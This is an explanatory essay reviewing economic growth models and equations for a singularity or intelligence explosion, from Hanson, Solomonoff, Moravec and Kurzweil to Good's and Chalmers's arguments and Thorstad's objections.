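Sandberg doubts that historical series can test the idea of an intelligence explosion. That doubt would apply even to a perfect fit, because the fit would describe a feedback loop that runs through people, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin only once a machine could design better machines. Two worlds could have identical statistics from the Stone Age until that moment, even if the machine then set off an explosion in one and improved itself only slightly in the other.

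The slowdown in economic growth since 1970 is weak evidence against a singularity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* attributes the slowdown partly to falling birth rates, and notes that such biological limits might matter less if machines could substitute for human labour. The long acceleration before 1970 is equally weak evidence for one, because population growth caused much of it.

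History can still inform how stable we expect growth to be. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that even people who trust none of the models should assign some probability to explosive growth, because growth has sped up greatly before. Roodman similarly thinks that forecasters who expect stagnation should give his model a little weight, which would noticeably raise the probability they assign to extreme outcomes. This is a reasonable argument against ruling out another acceleration, but there have been too few past accelerations to estimate a date or a believable probability.

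An intelligence explosion that spread slowly through the whole economy should show up beforehand in figures such as investment and productivity. The economist William Nordhaus has looked for these signs in modern statistics, which are far more reliable than population estimates for 10,000 BCE.

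## Economies in which machines replace workers

Nordhaus looked for signs that computers are replacing human workers in the economy. The signs to expect depend on how an economy grows when machines can replace workers. The simplest model of this growth leaves out workers.

### An economy that reinvests everything

The economist Wassily Leontief described production as a set of fixed recipes. To make one unit of its product, an industry uses up certain amounts of other industries' products and needs a certain stock of buildings and equipment. In Sandberg's version, X(t) lists the output of every industry in year t, the table A gives the materials they use up per unit, and the table B gives the equipment they need per unit. Households receive what remains:

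Y(t) = X(t) − AX(t) − B[X(t+1) − X(t)]

If the economy reinvests everything, Y is zero, and solving for next year's output gives

X(t+1) = X(t) + B⁻¹(1 − A)X(t)

(Sandberg's printed solution has a sign error, but this form follows from his first equation.) Suppose there is only one industry. For each unit it makes in a year, it uses up half a unit of its own product and needs five units of equipment. The remaining half unit becomes new equipment, a tenth of what is needed to make one more unit a year, so output grows by 10 per cent a year. With many industries, outputs tend towards fixed proportions and then all grow at the same rate.

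This growth is only exponential. Twice as many factories produce twice as much new equipment, so the economy keeps growing by the same percentage. The rate cannot rise because production methods never improve. Growth usually stays exponential even if households consume part of the output.

People do not normally reinvest everything. Sandberg describes another model, by Hanson, in which an economy can grow in two modes. In the slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment. In the fast mode, returns are so high that people save nearly all they can, and only their total wealth limits investment. Hanson extrapolated past savings rates and estimated that the switch to the fast mode would come near 2150, but the fast mode requires finely tuned assumptions.

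### Research that gets harder

Once an economy also needs workers and their number is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the last. Growth then stops unless technology improves, and older models simply assumed that it would. In endogenous growth models, technology is itself a product of the economy, which devotes people and equipment to research. The economist Charles Jones proposed a widely used rule for this in 1995:

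A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is now the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields 41 per cent more progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With λ = 1 and β = 0, this is the rule in Kremer's model, where each researcher always improves technology by the same percentage. With β = 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology has doubled.

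Technology (A) grows at a steady rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, where L is the number of researchers. That steady rate is λn/β, where n is the growth rate of L. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 3, at which technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. If that number stops growing, technology rises only like the cube root of time. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research drives technology, but its long-run growth rate depends on population growth.

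Machines could break this dependence, since an economy can build them much faster than it can raise and educate people. Sandberg describes a model in which research also uses capital, K:

A′ = cK^κ L^γ A^θ

The exponent θ corresponds to 1 − β in Jones's rule. Output in turn pays for more capital, and with a fixed population, capital grows roughly in step with technology in the long run. K^κ A^θ then behaves much like A^(κ+θ), so the model has a finite-time singularity if κ + θ is above 1. With κ = 0.6 and θ = 0.5, neither capital nor past technology could produce a singularity alone, but together they do. With θ = −2, which corresponds to β = 3, κ would have to exceed 3, which is hardly plausible because doubling the equipment would then make research more than eight times as productive.

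### Machines that do people's jobs

In Sandberg's model, people still have to operate the economy's machines. Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* examines what would happen if computers became cheap enough to take over people's jobs. In his model, ordinary computers complement workers by making their work more valuable, while intelligent computers substitute for workers by doing their jobs.

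At first, intelligent machines cost more than people, so nobody buys them. Ordinary computers make the economy more productive, and wages rise with output per head. But computer prices keep falling, and eventually a machine costs no more than the worker it could replace. From then on, no employer will pay a person more than the machine would cost, so wages fall along with computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on.

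Hanson worked this out with deliberately cautious numbers. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 34.7 per cent a year. The exponents in his production equation are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. The growth rate of output before the switch is

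(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent a year

Afterwards machines supply nearly all the labour, so labour's 0.25 moves to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent a year

In Hanson's model, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Raising the three exponents by a fifth reduces it to less than six months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that the exponent on human labor falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

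In another version, people's advantage over computers varies by job, and machines first take the jobs where it is smallest. Hanson calculated that machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. This requires output per person to grow by 22 per cent a year and the human advantage to be only three times as large at the three-quarters point as at the quarter point.

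In Hanson's model, the economy shifts from one exponential growth rate to a much faster one, which is a regime change rather than a singularity. This result depends heavily on his assumption that technology improves at a constant rate however fast the economy grows. When he instead let technology improve with production experience, reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth was no longer possible and the growth rate kept rising.

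Growth accelerates in Hanson's model because factories can produce as many machine workers as the economy can use, even though the machines are no cleverer than the people they replace. If every human worker instead became twice as productive overnight but nobody could copy them, then by Hanson's equation output would eventually be about 43 per cent higher but would still grow by 4.3 per cent a year. A person takes about two decades to grow up and learn a job, whereas a machine's training can be copied to every other machine. Copyable workers would also restore the loop in Kremer's model that falling birth rates broke.

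The Malthusian part of that model also reappears. The machine population grows faster than output, so consumption per worker, counting machines as workers, falls rapidly. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the economy's capital, but those who lived on wages alone would not.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Hanson's results depend on machines being able to do nearly every job. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, they may hold back the rest of the economy. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. When the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another's, buyers use σ per cent more of it relative to the other. If σ is below 1, an input's share of spending therefore falls as it gets cheaper.

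In an economy with two equally important tasks, machines produce a growing amount, a, of the first, while people continue to produce one unit of the second (b = 1). If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks, σ, is ½, total output is the harmonic mean of the two amounts, 2/(1/a + 1/b). If σ is 1, it is their geometric mean, √(ab).

| Units of the automated task | Total if σ = ½ | Total if σ = 1 | Total if σ = 2 |
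|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Infinite | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

With σ = ½, even infinite output of one task only doubles the total. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining task a weak link, after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest one. They derive a general formula for the gain from infinite productivity in tasks that account for a share s of spending:

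(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. If AI took over all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20 per cent at σ = 0.3, 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and about 240 per cent at σ = 0.75. The argument that the gains would be limited therefore holds only if σ is well below 1.

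These gains are also too low for an economy that has had time to adjust, because the formula keeps the output of the other tasks fixed. In the two-task example, suppose half the workers start on each task. If the workers whose task is automated move to the other task and double its output, total output quadruples instead of doubling.

Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) models an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation continues but never finishes. Nearly all tasks are eventually automated, yet the economy can settle into ordinary exponential growth, with about two-thirds of income still going to workers. This is possible because automated goods become so cheap that they make up a modest share of spending, as food does in rich countries. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost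 disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

Automating research in the same way raises growth without making it explode. A fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 3, automation that makes researchers 3 per cent more effective every year adds one percentage point to the annual growth rate of technology.

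If σ is exactly 1, by contrast, a singularity doesn't require full automation. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do in making goods and k their share in research. With a fixed population, and output proportional to technology, Aghion and colleagues' condition for a singularity is

k / [β(1 − m)] > 1

With β = 3 and equal shares in both sectors, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks to produce a singularity. Philip Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one. With σ below 1, the remaining quarter of the tasks would limit growth even if machines did the other three-quarters.

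A fully automated economy could also be held back by weak links other than human labor. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. They argue that a superintelligent machine would not remove such limits, just as a better fisherman would not change what is in the pond.

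### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017) argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that a singularity depends on whether information can replace "stuff", meaning labour, energy and natural resources. It requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between information and stuff in production. An elasticity above 1 in consumption alone would speed up growth, because consumers would spend more and more on fast-improving goods, but growth would not become unbounded.

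Nordhaus first tested consumer demand, using American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. If demand were elastic, the categories whose prices fell fastest should have taken a growing share of spending. Over the whole period their share fell instead, although results varied between categories and decades. This is good evidence of Baumol's effect in the past, but an average over 89 categories could miss one that eventually comes to dominate spending, and he acknowledges that a single such category would be enough.

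Other tests concern production. According to a summary in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should accelerate before a singularity, but it has been slowing. Capital's share of income should also approach 100 per cent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, meaning not before 2100 in the post's interpretation.

According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in the United States rose, as predicted, from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 per cent, but the pace may not stay constant. In a simulation by Nordhaus, quoted on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. At that elasticity, a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker increases capital's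 share only from a third to 44 per cent. The share would therefore stay far below 100 per cent for most of the approach to a singularity, so a low share today is only weak evidence against a singularity more than a few decades away.

The tests also use data from an economy in which machines could do only some kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti distinguish substitution between tasks, which they consider difficult, from substitution within a task, where a good enough machine can replace a person completely. Low elasticities in past data are evidence about substitution between tasks, but they don't show whether machines will one day be able to do the tasks that remain.

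### How soon the last tasks could go

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The gain came from handing tasks to machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same work. They asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

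They then simulated the future with σ = 0.3, assuming that research also benefits from automation. If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, provided that machines eventually take over every task. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent, the rate at which people improve. At past rates of improvement, the cases with full and partial automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

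The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, already about twice the actual rate. Other critics think the scenario is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes growth of 13 per cent for 2040, apparently from a later version, but expects at least 30 per cent because automation will come earlier. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

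Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, review the models' long-run results but not the transition. This avoids much of the objection about bottlenecks, since a task that limits growth for fifty years doesn't change the long-run result if machines eventually do it. Jones and Tonetti count them, along with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 review, among those who consider explosive growth possible once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

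In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model feedback between industries with an elasticity (σ) of 1, which leaves out weak links. They accept that weak links are important, but argue that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset the growing cost of the remaining ones.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He concludes that the economy will then automate every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and that people may keep some work that growth does not depend on. In his model, as in Hanson's, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and output grows as fast as the supply of computing power.

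## Computers that speed up their own design

In Hanson's model of machine labour, computer prices halve every two years without explanation. Between 1985 and 2003, Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tried to explain this trend with equations in which computers help to design better computers. Their equations are similar, but only some of them reach infinity in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

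In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked how that rate would change once machines could do research about as well as people. He expected the first such machine to cost a great deal to train and the next one very little, because the first machine's memory could be copied. Once the machines did as much research as the world's computer scientists, the total effort would have doubled, so he assumed that costs would then halve every two years.

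Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the research. If computers double in speed in two years, the digital researchers running on them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

In Solomonoff's own model, people keep working and somebody has to pay for the machines. He used two equations:

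C′ = Rx

x′/x = AC

C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and equals 1 when there are only people. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. The constant A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if people work alone.

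Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives C″ = ACC′. Integrating this gives

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the C² term, C becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave dates for three levels of spending, and Sandberg repeats them. Integrating the equation directly gives slightly earlier dates.

| Yearly spending, R | Years to infinity (Solomonoff) | Years to infinity (direct integration) |
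|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 delays the singularity by only 17 years, because computing gets ten times cheaper every 13 years even without computers speeding up their own design.

Solomonoff also estimated dates. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost 100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to 100 million by about 2025. Spending 10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and his model then reaches infinity in about 2036. In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, but had probably overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, since the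 parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, not as something that would happen. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

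This hundredfold growth depends on the least believable part of the curve. With R = 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years and nearly 12 times after ten, about a year before the curve reaches infinity. It reaches 100 times only about six weeks before the infinity, when computing power per dollar would be doubling every two weeks. If the equations hold only until the final year, the community still grows about twelvefold, which would be remarkable.

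The outcome depends on the assumption that A stays constant, so that a given number of researchers always achieves the same percentage improvement. Solomonoff knew that past improvement had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He thought the technologies then in sight would suffice for several more factors of ten, and described his confidence in later ones as faith based on past performance. Sandberg adds that the model starts only when machines reach near-human ability, and that it describes one research community rather than technology as a whole.

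### Moravec's search for the threshold

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left out money and concentrated on how knowledge affects computers. If W is the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, he first assumed that

V = e^W

so each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. He had independent innovations in mind. A better sorting method might halve the computation that a task needs, and a better circuit design might double the number of components on a chip. Together they make the computer four times as fast.

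If a constant number of people work unaided, knowledge grows steadily (W′ = 1) and V = e^t, the ordinary exponential improvement known as Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, W′ = V. The solution is then V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec considered a mixture the most realistic case:

W′ = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Here V also measures how much computers contribute to research compared with people. The table shows how much time is left at different values of V, assuming people alone would double computer speed every two years.

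| Computers' contribution relative to people's | Pace of progress relative to people alone | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 13 years |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 7 years |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 years |
| 10 times as large | 11 times | 3 months |

In this model, progress seven years before the singularity is only 10 per cent faster than it would be without the computers' help. Few people would notice that difference in chip statistics, so a steady hardware trend is weak evidence that computers are not starting to speed up their own design.

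Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and more knowledge takes more computing to search. He therefore tried slower relationships. The model still produces a singularity if V = e^√W, and even if V = W², which he justified by supposing that each computer's speed and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If V = W, knowledge grows only exponentially and there is no singularity. Sandberg mistakenly calls the weakened relationships concave, meaning that they flatten out as W rises. A concave function never outgrows a straight line, so it cannot produce a singularity here.

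In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec, surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity, looked for the threshold between W and W² at which one appears. He tried one function after another in a computer algebra program and arrived at the same boundary as the convergence test described earlier. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, while W(1 + log W) produces only doubly exponential growth.

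The programmer Hal Finney doubted the other half of the model, that knowledge will keep growing in proportion to total computing power. In a comment quoted by Hanson (1999) in the mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec*, Finney argued that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort.

Whether this removes the singularity depends on how knowledge affects speed. Suppose quadrupling the computing power only doubles the rate of discovery, so W′ = √V. If V = e^W, there is still a singularity, because √V = e^(W/2) is also exponential in W. If V = W², then W′ = W, so knowledge grows exponentially and there is no singularity. Finney's objection is therefore strong against Moravec's cautious versions but weak against his original one.

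### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil used the same two quantities but did not arrive at a singularity in the mathematical sense. According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), evolution and technology both use the results of one stage to create the next, so progress accelerates. Progress in any particular technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new technology then takes over. He counted five such technologies in computing, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

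In his basic model, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge and adds to knowledge at a proportional rate:

V = c₁W

W′ = c₂V

Together these give W′ = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. But Kurzweil had plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century and found faster growth than that. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To reproduce this acceleration he added the resources that society spends on computing, N, which grow exponentially at their own rate:

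N = c₃e^(c₄t)

W′ = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which grows exponentially, so W grows doubly exponentially. The solution printed in the 2001 essay reduces to e^(Ct²), whose growth rate rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Sandberg repeats that form. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

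Neither solution reaches infinity in finite time, and Kurzweil did not want one that does. He defined the singularity as a nearly vertical phase of growth that would look like a rupture to people with today's minds, although mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". But the curve he fitted to the 49 machines is not close to vertical in this century. Its doubling time is about 14 months in 2000 and still about four months in 2100. His case for a rupture therefore needs more than computing, and he argued that the singularity would come from many technologies reinforcing one another.

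Sandberg finds it unclear why N, the spending on computing, should grow at a fixed rate independently of knowledge, when knowledge makes the economy richer and computers more useful. If N rises with W, say as W^0.1, then W′ is proportional to W^1.1 and W reaches a finite-time singularity after all. Sandberg writes that any positive feedback from W to N would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because if N rises only like log W, W grows doubly exponentially without a finite-time singularity.

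The objection is convincing, since Kurzweil's own principles include the feedback that his equation omits. One is that as computation becomes more cost-effective, society devotes more resources to improving it. In the appendix, he writes that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. His equation includes neither effect because N follows its own exponential.

His assumption that V is proportional to W is also weaker than his description of innovation implies. He called it conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, which is Moravec's argument for V = e^W. He acknowledged in the appendix that growth proportional to an exponential of W ends in a singularity.

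### The argument over infinite knowledge

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations in 2003. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil found it difficult to justify in theory a growth rate proportional to knowledge, W, raised to a power greater than 1. He thought he could justify W log W, based on the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil considered this an overestimate, because doubling the size of the internet would increase its value to him but not double it. He therefore assumed that the value to each user grows like log n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n.

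A network effect of this kind gives W′ = W + W log W, which is Moravec's equation for doubly exponential growth. Kurzweil took the match with his historical data as support. But the value that users get from the internet is different from the rate at which researchers make discoveries, and he offered no measurement linking the two. The argument also replaces his earlier explanation rather than supporting it, because the network effect and exponentially growing spending together would produce triply exponential growth, which is faster than the growth he wanted to explain.

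Kurzweil's other reason, Ord reports, was that he did not see how a finite world could yield "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing". This is a good reason to expect any singular equation to fail before it reaches infinity, but it doesn't favour a double exponential. A quantity that starts at 1 and follows the double exponential W′ = W + W log W exceeds 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after slightly more than five units of time. A finite world therefore rules out both curves in the long run, but it doesn't show which one growth follows until then.

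### What happened to the hardware trend

The price of computing has fallen faster than Solomonoff assumed but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an older analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips now used for most AI, doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch AI's newer *Chip performance per dollar* estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Kurzweil's fitted curve required a doubling about every 11 months by then. In the newer analysis, performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

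In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that by around 2023, 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By Epoch AI's figures, 1,000 dollars spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, where one operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations. This is a fourteenth of his target even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation, and less than a hundredth if a calculation means an 8-bit operation. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than half of either gap. At the recent pace, computing would reach the target some time in the 2030s, perhaps a decade late. That is a modest error for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but his error in the growth rate is more serious, because accelerating growth distinguished his model from Moore's law.

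Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks accelerated from about 4 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2023 to 60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Buyers presumably spent more because the chips had become more useful, which supports Sandberg's view that N depends on W. But part of this growth cannot last, because it comes from money shifted from other uses. Solomonoff had assumed spending of 10 million dollars a year. If his other figures were right, then at the present rate of spending his model would reach infinity within a few months of its starting point, so the speed of chip factories would matter far more than money.

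The most direct evidence on Solomonoff's constant A comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If A were constant, 18 times as many researchers would have cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks. It stayed at about two years, so A must have fallen by a factor of about 18. Moravec was therefore also wrong to picture a constant number of people producing a steady Moore's law.

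This decline would slow the feedback loop but not stop it. An 18-fold increase over about twenty doublings means that each doubling needed about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. In Ord's version of the halving series, digital researchers work twice as fast after each doubling but have 15 per cent more to do. The intervals are then 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, adding up to 4.7 years instead of 4. The total would remain finite unless each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the last. In Moravec's terms, speed has grown roughly as the fifth power of accumulated research effort, far above the exponent of 1 at which his singularity disappears.

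This calculation treats research effort as the only input and extends a trend from the past half-century to much better chips. Ord points out that Moore's law has also needed growing amounts of capital, that physics sets an ultimate limit, and that practical constraints limit how fast anyone can produce a new generation of chips. Faster digital researchers could shorten the design work, but they would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

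## The intelligence explosion: argument and equations

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil wrote equations for computers that become faster or cheaper. I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion was about machines that become more intelligent, and he supported it with a short argument instead of an equation.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned in three steps:

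1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Hardly anyone disputes Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. His inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines has a gap, because he compares the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people design a modern computer. A machine that outdoes each of them might not outdo all of them together. Its owners could close this gap by running many copies, if they could afford the hardware.

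Good's definition guarantees only that the first ultraintelligent machine can design a better one, which is not enough for an explosion. As the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010), if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design something better than anything people can design, then it can design something better than itself. The second machine is not a human design, so being able to beat human designers doesn't ensure that it can improve on itself.

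An endless series of improvements can still produce only a small total gain in intelligence. Chalmers considers a case where one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the machine it designs is 5 per cent more intelligent than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. No machine in this series is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original maker.

### Chalmers's version

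Chalmers rebuilt the argument with three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
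- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning events such as a war or a ban that keep people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could do everything the brain does, and John Searle argued that doing so would not give a program a mind. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus and Penrose still allowed the brain to be a mechanism, which people might copy by means other than a program. He answers Searle by defining intelligence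 as behaviour, since a machine that designs better machines would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is copying a brain into a computer, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. An opponent could object that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached such a limit.

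He bases the step to superintelligence on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and the gains compound with each generation. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of machine over that many generations.

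The proportionality thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence. But at one generation a year, the 49 generations take about half a century, and growth is only exponential. To get a rapid increase, he separately assumes that the machines run on much faster hardware than brains do. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, generation times halve as in Solomonoff's argument, and infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.

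Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument without referring to intelligence. He assumes a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises once G has risen far enough. If good programs can write better programs, G grows explosively and H eventually rises too.

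The weak point of this version is the link between G and H. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for the link to fail by modelling "narrow" and "broad" capabilities separately. AI systems might keep improving their scores on tests of AI research without getting better at other valuable work. Chalmers argues that even if G does not raise H itself, it may raise the ability to create systems with H. For example, a gifted designer of minds could design happy ones without being happy.

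Chalmers thought that if no explosion happened, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation. People might prevent it, or the machines might not try to build successors.

### Diminishing returns

Chalmers suggested that the proportionality thesis was the most promising target for critics of his argument, and was mildly disappointed when none of his commentators focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater. Because such growth would be extraordinary, he places the burden of proof on those who predict it.

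Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He also cites the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law.

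These figures make it likely that AI research will get harder too. They don't rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers would also grow. Computing power, for example, has grown far faster than the research needed for each doubling, so digital researchers running on the latest chips would still have made progress at an increasing rate.

Thorstad has a better objection, about how much intelligence that computing power produces. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential hardware improvements brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

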